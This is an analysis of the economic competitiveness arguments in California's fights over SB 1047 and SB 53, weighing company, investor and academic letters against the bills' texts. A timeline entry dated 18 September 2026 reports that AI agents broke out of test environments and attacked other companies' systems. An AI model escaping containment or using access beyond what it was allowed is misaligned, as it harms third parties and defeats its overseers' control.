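# Competitiveness arguments in California's fights over frontier AI bills

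## The two bills and the claims made against them

In 2024 and 2025 the California legislature passed two bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047) on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both bills dealt with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon. Much of the fight was about economics. Opponents predicted that the rules would push companies out of the state, discourage research and weaken the American lead in AI. Supporters replied that the rules would do none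 of this, or would even help the industry.

### Why California matters

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive to the south, so a California statute on frontier models reaches most of the leading American developers in their home state. According to the Governor of California's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are in the state, and Bay Area companies received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024. The announcement also reports that California had 15.7% of all American AI job postings that year, compared with 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York.

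The figure of 32 companies had already appeared in a June 2025 release from the Governor of California (2025), and it appeared again in September 2026 in the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The same number probably appeared three times in fifteen months because one list was reused, not because three separate counts agreed. The figure is good evidence of the state's importance in the industry, but it does little to show whether that importance has changed.

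### How a bill becomes law in the state

A bill has to pass both the Senate and the Assembly, and if the second chamber amends it, the first must agree to the changes. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign or veto it, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. For bills that arrive when the session ends, the period is 30 days. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that in 2026 legislators finished on 31 August and the governor had until 30 September. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law, because California has no equivalent of the federal "pocket veto". Most new laws take effect on the following 1 January.

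The legislature can override a veto within 60 days by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California Globe notes that it has not done so since 1979. The fate of SB 1047 in September 2024 therefore depended on Governor Gavin Newsom.

### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have covered a model only if training it both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model would have become a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and changed only with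 inflation, so a university laboratory or a young start-up would have had no duties as a developer unless it spent sums on that scale on a single model.

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and build the capability for a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and send that version to the Attorney General. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for "critical harms" and when it would shut a model down. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The most demanding clause prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and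 evaluation, if the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such a harm.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year. It would have required a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance and the company to report any safety incident within 72 hours. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

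The large civil penalties applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community and one for the AI industry, would have approved the agency's regulations and guidance.

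The bill was hardest to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company did not have to recall copies from other people's computers. The duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. The bill also voided contract terms that would have passed the resulting liability on to users. A company that published its weights could therefore face questions about what others later did with them, although the law would have judged only whether the company's own precautions had been reasonable.

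The bill's text had changed a good deal by then. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that legislators softened the bill by dropping criminal penalties for perjury, narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and replacing a standard of "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last amendments to 22 August 2024. Some of the letters against the bill were written before that date and attack provisions that are not in the final version.

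### SB 53 as Newsom signed it

The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of its successor, SB 53. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts computing power used for later fine-tuning towards the total. It has no cost threshold, but instead defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies face the heaviest duties, according to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

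A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and uses outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Every frontier developer must also publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new model, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. As *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies gain the means to check that evidence.

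Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas under SB 1047 a theft that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm was enough.

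SB 53 protects whistleblowing by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel. SB 1047 protected a wider range of employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

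SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the bill classifies as large, though penalties for several violations could add up. Unlike the cap in SB 1047, it does not rise with the cost of the model.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing cost | More than 10^26 operations, no cost threshold |
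| Fine-tuned models | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Later training counts towards the 10^26 total |
| Company size | No revenue test | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety document | Protocol before training; redacted version public | Public framework; duty to follow it |
| Limit on release | Ban where the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None |
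| Shutdown capability | Mandatory | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, plus some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
| Maximum civil penalty on developers | 10% of computing cost, then 30%; damages also possible | $1 million per violation |
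| New state board | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models | None |

Both bills also provided for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

### Four claims about competitiveness

Opponents' economic predictions come down to four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The *relocation claim* is that companies, founders or engineers will leave California because of a law, as when a founder sets up in Austin rather than San Francisco to avoid the rules. Evidence for the claim would include developers under the law moving their headquarters or research staff after it passed, or the state's share of AI jobs falling while its share of other technology work held up. Stable or growing shares would be evidence against it. A single announcement of departure is weak evidence, since executives also move for taxes and housing costs and risk nothing by blaming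 a law. Both statutes define a developer by the model it trains, and neither definition mentions where the company has its headquarters. On the face of the text, a company that moved to Texas but still offered its models in California would remain covered.

That makes the *non-release claim* the more natural threat, in which developers stay where they are but withhold models from Californian users. A San Francisco company might, for instance, launch its newest model only in the other 49 states. This claim is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone in California can see whether a model is available there on launch day. A launch that skipped California, probably because of the law, would support the claim, and a record of simultaneous launches would undermine it. SB 1047 complicates the test a little because it prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models, so a developer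 that withheld one would have been obeying the bill. The claim works as a criticism only for models that were safe enough to release but that cautious lawyers would have blocked.

The *chilling claim* is that a law will discourage research, start-ups or the open release of models even if no company relocates. Kohler cites Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, who argued that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development" because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Wiener replied by pointing to the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and to the amendments that limited key duties to models under the developer's control. A fall in open-weight releases among developers under the law, but not among comparable developers outside it, would be evidence of a chill, as would a cluster of models just below the computing threshold. Continued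 open releases above the threshold would be evidence against it. The claim is hard to test because projects that were never started leave no record, and companies also close their models for commercial reasons.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and several trade associations made the *national-lead claim*, which holds that a state law will make the United States lose ground to foreign competitors, above all China. In Kohler's summary, they predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than the harm that people do with them, would undermine American competitiveness. The claim would gain support if the gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed after the law took effect and American developers could trace delays to their duties under it. A narrower gap alone would be weak evidence, because chips, capital and talent also affect the gap. For the same reason, a stable or growing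 American lead would be only weak evidence against the claim.

These claims can be true or false separately, so an argument that proves one cannot take the other three for granted. A law could chill open releases without causing any company to move its offices. If a laboratory moved from San Francisco to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the country's position against China would not change. Withholding a model from Californians would hurt users in the state but might not affect the pace of research.

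All four also depend on what would have happened without the law. California's AI industry could grow after a law passes and still grow more slowly than it otherwise would have. SB 1047 is even harder to judge because it never took effect and so has no results to observe. SB 53's effects can be observed, but it is a milder law, with no audits, shutdown duty or ban on release. If companies stay in California under SB 53, the predictions that it would drive them out were wrong, but that is only modest evidence about what SB 1047 would have done.

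### Timeline

The dates of the early votes come from two FastDemocracy bill histories, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047.
- 21 May 2024: The Senate passed it, by 32 votes to 1 according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).
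- 28 and 29 August 2024: The Assembly passed an amended version and the Senate agreed to it.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting, in the passage that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* quotes, that it ignored whether a system operates in high-risk settings.
- 7 January 2025: Wiener introduced SB 53.
- 28 May 2025: The Senate passed it without a vote against.
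- 17 June 2025: A group of experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto published its report on frontier AI policy.
- 12 and 13 September 2025: The Assembly passed SB 53 with amendments, and the Senate accepted them by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* records.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 took effect.
- 4 June 2026: Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill in the House of Representatives that would displace state AI laws for three years.
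- 14 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.
- September 2026: Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state recognition of independent AI verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.
- 18 September 2026: After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Newsom ordered recommendations on outside audits, a "kill switch" and wider incident reporting. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that some of these ideas came from the bill he had vetoed.
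- 22 October 2026: The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois.
- 18 November 2026: The state published the recommendations. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

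## Company and investor letters against SB 1047

Between June and September 2024, companies, investors and trade groups sent California officials many letters against SB 1047. Most of the letters said the bill would drive companies out of the state, and many added that it would discourage research or help China. OpenAI and Anthropic sent letters on the same day in August and reached opposite conclusions about the bill.

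### What the letters predicted

Y Combinator, an incubator for very young companies, organised the first large letter in June, and more than 140 founders signed it. Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024) quotes the letter's warning that the bill could "gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent". Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said in a statement quoted in *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) that the letter had come together in less than 48 hours. The signatories included healthcare and finance companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

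The founders also argued that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burden, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California" (quoted in Wiener 2024, his reply of 1 July). Most of the signatories probably had no such incentive, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their stake was mainly in the larger models they built on, and a start-up in San Francisco can use those models wherever they are developed. The letter is therefore good evidence that founders were worried but weak evidence that they planned to move.

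Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter in the same month. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that he complained that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes his prediction that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". It also quotes a letter from Google, which expected California to become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

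Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed case. On 2 August its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, answered Wiener's July letter point by point. He predicted that the bill would hinder investment, push technology companies out of the state and weaken the American position while Chinese developers were catching up (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). Ramaswamy noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. He named Apple, HP and Tesla as companies that had moved their headquarters or built major sites elsewhere.

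These figures describe the technology industry as a whole, and AI was doing much better. Bay Area AI start-ups raised 52.6% of the world's funding for such companies in 2023, according to a study that opponents of the bill circulated. The corporate moves date from 2020 and 2021, and the headline Ramaswamy cited for HP's move attributes it to saving costs and recruiting talent. Regulation may have been part of those costs, but the letter does not separate it from rent or wages.

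Ramaswamy's European examples are more relevant. Meta had said it would not release a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the European Union, and Apple had warned that it might delay some AI features there. Both cases support the non-release claim, since they show that large companies sometimes withhold products from a big market because of its rules. But Apple's complaint was about a European competition law, and neither example involves a company moving its offices.

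OpenAI's letter of 21 August contains the best-known version of the relocation claim. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI (2024) offered no data for this, and Kwon did not say that OpenAI itself would leave. He relied on a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. Her example, in the text posted by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), was Meta's decision to withhold a release from Europe, which Andreessen Horowitz had already used. That one case, which did not involve relocation, was therefore the only evidence behind OpenAI's prediction that people would leave. Kwon spent most of the letter arguing that the federal government, not California,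 should regulate frontier models.

Brice (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*, reports that Wiener called the idea of companies fleeing the state a "tired argument" and said that the bill would apply to companies serving Californians wherever they had their headquarters. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees, called the fear of a mass exodus "contrived" and wrote that OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not followed through. That earlier threat is a reason to give Kwon's forecast less weight, though it does not prove the forecast wrong.

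### The coalitions

Think tanks and trade associations sent joint letters with similar predictions. In June, ten signatories from groups such as the R Street Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics warned that compliance costs "could drive businesses out of California". They also argued that because California had a budget deficit and relied heavily on capital gains taxes, even a marginal shift of AI start-ups to other states could hurt the state's finances. This claim is more careful than OpenAI's because it could be true even if only some companies left.

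The National Venture Capital Association made the same fiscal point in a letter on 6 August. It reported that more than 4,200 Californian AI start-ups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and predicted that the burden on small teams would encourage developers to relocate to other states or countries (NVCA, 2024). The association also objected to a test for "hazardous capability". Ramaswamy had quoted different wording from the bill four days earlier, so the association was probably criticizing an older draft.

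On the same day, Engine (2024), a group that lobbies for start-ups, accepted that the bill would cover only a handful of developers at first, but argued that it would send "a clear signal against model development". Some developers, it said, might respond by working outside California or by doing AI work other than training models.

In a letter posted by NetChoice (2024), a separate coalition of eight groups argued that uncertainty about which models the bill covered would discourage investment. They objected in particular to the cost threshold, because large customers negotiate their own cloud contracts, which makes an "average market price" hard to establish. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and feared it would deter small businesses from using open-source models.

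The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill 49 to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the associations turned to the governor. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce and 13 other organisations asked for a veto. CalChamber (2024) warned that the bill would "drive investment to other tech hubs both inside and outside the U.S." and let other countries dominate AI. Six days later NVCA (2024), which had signed that request, sent Newsom its own letter with the same warning in nearly the same words. The venture capitalists' August letter also shares whole phrases with the June coalition's. The letters are therefore not independent forecasts, though their number shows how broad the opposition was.

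### The study behind the campaign

The campaign's only economic research was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a six-page set of slides dated 12 August. Its main conclusion was that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or leave the state. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised this nine days later in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

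Encina collected published figures on the size of the industry and argued from the text of the bill that companies would face uncertainty. The consultants did not estimate what compliance would cost or how many companies would leave, and they presented no survey of companies' plans. They acknowledged that the potential loss was hard to quantify because the industry was so young.

Most of the figures therefore measure what California had, not what it would lose under the bill. Encina counted 32 of *Forbes*'s 50 most promising private AI companies in the state, and $27.4 billion of funding for Bay Area AI start-ups in 2023. For jobs, it used the federal category of research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which had 111,259 employees in California with total wages of $24.0 billion. Encina calculated that these workers paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.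 The category includes OpenAI and Anthropic, but also much research unrelated to AI, so the tax figure overstates the revenue that an AI law could put at risk.

Encina reported that capital gains tax revenue had grown from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years and called this a 32% increase, when it is about 132%. The Chamber repeated the error. The mistake does not affect the argument about the bill, but it suggests that nobody checked the slides very closely.

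Two arguments connect these figures to the conclusion. First, Encina argued that start-ups could not be sure they fell below the $100 million threshold, because it was unclear whether salaries, data or earlier training runs counted. Its source was an interview with a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents. The final text settled much of this question by counting only the cost of computing power, at average cloud prices. Second, Encina cited research on "adversarial attacks", inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, to argue that even large developers might be unable to show that their models posed no unreasonable risk. This is a serious point about liability, but it does not establish whether a company would respond by moving, buying insurance or testing more.

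The Chamber's own veto request is hard to reconcile with the study, because it put the possible loss of future tax revenue in the "tens of millions of dollars". Even $90 million would be less than 5% of the income tax that Encina attributed to that single job category, and a loss that small seems unlikely if substantial portions of the industry left.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic was critical at first, telling the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July that it would support the bill only if legislators made a list of changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted the state to hold companies liable if a poor safety plan led to a catastrophe, rather than enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred. It also asked legislators to drop plans for a regulator called the Frontier Model Division, remove the requirement for cloud companies to check their customers, and extend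 the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. The company feared that an inexperienced regulator with vague powers might hurt start-ups and impede innovation.

Legislators adopted many of these changes. They eliminated the division and narrowed enforcement before harm, but kept the customer checks and the 72-hour deadline. SB 53 later gave developers the 15 days that Anthropic had wanted. In a second letter on 21 August, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was "not certain of this". Amodei wrote that companies like his could feasibly comply and that his earlier concerns about innovation had greatly diminished. He still worried that state guidance might become binding through the mandatory audits, and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred.

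Amodei's judgement is the best evidence in the letters on how burdensome the law would have been, because Anthropic trained frontier models and already had a safety policy similar to the one the bill required. Anthropic had applied that policy to two product launches and found it a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model. A developer without such a policy would have had more to do, and Anthropic may have benefited commercially from a rule that made rivals copy its practice. Still, Anthropic would have had strong reason to object if it had expected the law to drive it out of San Francisco, and neither letter predicts that companies would leave.

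Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also developing frontier models, supported the bill too. He wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it.

### Would moving have avoided the law?

The relocation claim holds only if complying with the law is costly, moving avoids that cost, and moving is cheaper than complying. Otherwise, a company that looks only at its costs has no reason to leave.

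The letters give little evidence on cost. Andreessen Horowitz, the National Venture Capital Association and the California Chamber of Commerce all called the burden heavy but did not estimate it, and OpenAI did not discuss compliance costs. Wiener replied that the extra cost would be small because the largest laboratories had already promised the White House to do this kind of safety testing. His reply is only partly convincing, because a legal duty brings auditors, lawyers and possible penalties that a voluntary promise does not. Compliance would have cost the large developers something, but probably not enough to threaten their business.

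Ramaswamy argued that start-ups would face these costs too, since many had raised well over $100 million. But the threshold measured spending on computing power for a single model, and a start-up could raise that much without spending it all on one model's computing. His objection that the draft covered fine-tuning regardless of cost was stronger. The final text exempted fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less.

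The main dispute was whether companies could avoid the bill's costs by moving. Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in July that the duties depended on doing business in California, not on having an office there, and he repeated this to Lofgren on 11 August (Wiener 2024). A laboratory that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it stopped doing business in California, the world's fifth-largest economy. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that threats to leave were therefore a straw man, and that companies had made similar threats over the state's privacy law. GovTech republished the report as *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*.

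Ramaswamy replied that the bill did not require a developer to do business in California, and he was right that its definition of a developer mentioned neither location nor customers. Wiener took this omission to mean that the bill would cover every developer with business in the state. But Ramaswamy relied on a legal presumption that a state's statutes apply only within its borders, and concluded that developers could escape the burden by leaving the state.

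Wiener's reading seems more natural for the ban on releasing dangerous models, because a company that offers a model to Californians is acting in California wherever its engineers work. His reading is weaker for the duties that applied before training, because a company could do all of that work in Texas. Even on Ramaswamy's reading, a company could not escape the bill just by moving its headquarters, because it would still be developing models in California if its researchers stayed in San Francisco.

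### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical San Francisco developer earns $2 billion a year before the costs of the law, including $300 million from customers in California. Compliance costs $30 million a year, including expected penalties. Moving the headquarters and research staff to Texas costs $100 million, or $20 million a year over five years. The table shows what the company earns each year from each choice.

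| Choice | Law follows business in California (Wiener) | Law stops at the state border (Andreessen Horowitz) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and comply | $1,970 million | $1,970 million |
| Move and keep Californian customers | $1,950 million | $1,980 million |
| Move and give up California | $1,680 million | $1,680 million |

If Wiener is right, the company would still have to comply after moving, and the move would leave it $20 million a year worse off. To escape the law, it would also have to give up its Californian customers. That would save money only if compliance cost more than $320 million, which is the $300 million of profit it earns from those customers plus the $20 million for the move. In this example, that is more than ten times what compliance costs.

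If Andreessen Horowitz is right, the company would save $10 million a year by moving instead of complying. That advantage is small, and if the move cost $200 million instead of $100 million, staying would be better even on this reading. Some researchers would also refuse to move, and losing them could easily cost the company more than it saved on auditors.

Profit is an awkward measure for companies that were losing money. Ramaswamy himself cited a report that OpenAI could lose $5 billion in 2024. Such a company would have to compare the cost of compliance with the profit it expected from Californians in later years. That comparison is less certain, but the same reasoning applies.

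The example also shows that the claim that developers would withhold models from Californians is weaker for developers based in the state. A developer that stayed in San Francisco and withheld a model would give up revenue and still have to meet the duties that applied before training. It would avoid only the risks that came with release. Withholding makes more sense for a developer based elsewhere, because the law might then not apply to it at all.

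### What the reply leaves open

Wiener's reply depends on the courts agreeing that California could regulate work done in other states. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce far more than it benefited Californians. Ramaswamy cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), noting that a majority of the justices had endorsed weighing a state law's burdens against its local benefits. The outcome of that case helps him less, because the Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Still, a ban on selling certain products in California is easier to defend than a requirement that a developer in Texas write a safety protocol before it has anything to sell. If a court had struck down only the duties on work done elsewhere, companies in California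 would have carried a burden that their competitors did not, and the claim that companies would relocate would have become much stronger.

A company might also leave because it expects later laws to be worse. Engine warned that regulators could extend the thresholds to more companies as computing became cheaper, and Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill put few limits on their discretion. Office leases and data centres last for years, so executives have reason to consider future laws too. But a stricter law would presumably also apply regardless of where a company is based, so moving early mainly protects it against rules that do depend on location, such as taxes and employment law. Moving early also makes it cheaper to abandon the Californian market later, because the company has already paid for the move.

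Enforcement is probably easier against a local company, even if the law is the same for everyone. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a shutdown, and a Californian judge has more direct power over executives and computers in San Francisco than over those in Austin. A company in Texas could spend months disputing the court's jurisdiction first. That delay would help a developer that expects to fight the state much more than one that intends to comply or needs to keep its Californian customers during the case.

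The hardest objection to answer is that founders may act on what they have heard about a law without reading it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would be "seen as creating a hostile environment for innovation", which can happen whatever its provisions. Carlos Gaitan, who runs a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, told reporters that the bill did not cover his models but might as they grew, and that he could then be liable if an arsonist used one of his forecasts. The $100 million threshold made this very unlikely. But a founder with three employees can start in Austin for almost nothing, so even a mistaken fear of the bill may be enough to keep the company out of California.

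Opponents of the bill helped spread such fears. Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", although the perjury clause in the draft applied only to people who knowingly lied to the state. If some founders chose Texas because of that claim, California would still have lost their companies, but a clearer explanation of the bill might have kept them as effectively as a veto.

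## Academic letters and op-eds for and against SB 1047

University researchers who opposed SB 1047 worried more that companies would stop publishing their models than that they would leave California. Academic laboratories and small companies rarely train large models. They study or adapt open-weight models that Meta and a few others have paid to train. The bill placed no duties on these laboratories and small companies, but they would lose access to such models if it made publishing too risky for the developers. Other prominent researchers supported the bill and thought its critics had misread it.

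### Li's op-ed

The best-known academic attack on the bill was Li (2024), *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August 2024. Li argued that the bill would do the most damage to the public sector, universities and "little tech". Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress soon cited her article, and Newsom later asked her to help lead his working group on frontier AI.

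Li objected that the bill would hold the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, although no developer can foresee every use. She also feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter open-source programmers, and that students and academics, who already had far less data and computing power than the large companies, would then lose access to the open-weight models they study.

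She acknowledged that academic models were too small for the bill to cover. But she wrote that if governments invested more in public research, universities would come to train models above the bill's threshold and be regulated as developers. The final text gives this worry little support. Only a "person" could be a developer, and the definition of a person listed individuals, companies and any other "nongovernmental organization". The University of California, a state institution, was therefore arguably exempt whatever it spent. Stanford is private, but the bill would have covered it only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a single model, or more than $10 million to fine-tune one that the bill already covered.

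### Other academic opponents

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and wrote a popular software library for training AI, had raised similar objections in April in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024). He compared a model to a word processor or web browser, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. If the makers of such tools were liable, he argued, only large companies with legal teams could afford to create them. He also expected researchers to avoid promising work for fear of triggering the law, and some to leave the state.

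In June, Howard (2024) recommended in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that legislators regulate AI systems instead of models. He later added a note that, according to the Assembly's privacy committee, the bill's original definitions were meant to do this but failed to because of a drafting error. The final bill restricted making a model available to the public, which includes publishing its weights, so his main objection still applied.

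Andrew Ng (2024), a computer scientist known for his online courses, argued in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* that if the law held makers of electric motors liable for guided bombs, the public would lose blenders and dialysis machines too. The analogy exaggerates the reach of the bill, which covered only mass casualties and comparable disasters. It is harder to dismiss his technical argument that there is no known defence against people who fine-tune an open model to remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

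A second article by Ng (2024), *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, criticized the bill's wording. Developers would have to assess the harms their model might enable and certify the result under penalty of perjury, although leading researchers disagreed about what those harms were. Ng also feared that a jury might decide years later that sensible precautions had not been "reasonable". He expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to withhold their most advanced models.

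One of Ng's quotations is misleading. He complained that developers would have to prevent unsafe modifications of "all covered model derivatives", and put an ellipsis after those words. In both the June summary and the final text, the next words are "controlled by the developer", so he probably left out the limit that addressed much of his complaint.

Researchers from seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford signed a joint statement against the bill. CalChamber (2024) reports that they called forecasts of AI risk unscientific and expected the bill to harm research by reducing open releases. They also said the bill's exceptions for open-weight models were insufficient. This objection is better informed than Li's, since she did not mention the exceptions.

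In September, opponents addressed *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* to Newsom. The signatories included Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, Surya Ganguli of Stanford and Yann LeCun of New York University. Gonzalez commented that the bill would "kill open-source development of models", which he considered essential for research, including AI safety research. The list had 228 entries by mid-September, but at least four people appeared twice and only about ten held university teaching posts. Most of the others were founders, engineers and investors.

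Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote beside his signature that his company had begun moving its corporate offices out of California because of the bill. This was more concrete than anything in the company letters, though he was seeking a veto and had reason to sound determined. Nous was best known for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models, so the bill probably would have imposed few duties on it. Moving also would not have helped Nous if the bill had led Meta to stop publishing weights, since start-ups outside California would have lost access to them too.

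Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser), EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), and Hugging Face (a company that hosts open models) sent Wiener a more conciliatory letter on 8 August (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face 2024). They welcomed the plan for a public computing cluster but asked for changes to the rest of the bill, including a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", firmer limits on the new regulator's power to change the thresholds, and a definition of open source that included models released with some restrictions on use. They doubted that any developer could identify tests sufficient to show that modified copies of its model were safe.

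### The supporters' replies

The day after Li's article appeared, four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers in support of the bill. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing work freely. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, gave five reasons why start-ups would not leave:

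- The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- Large developers had already promised to take many of the same precautions.
- Rules in Europe and China were more restrictive.
- The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever their headquarters were.
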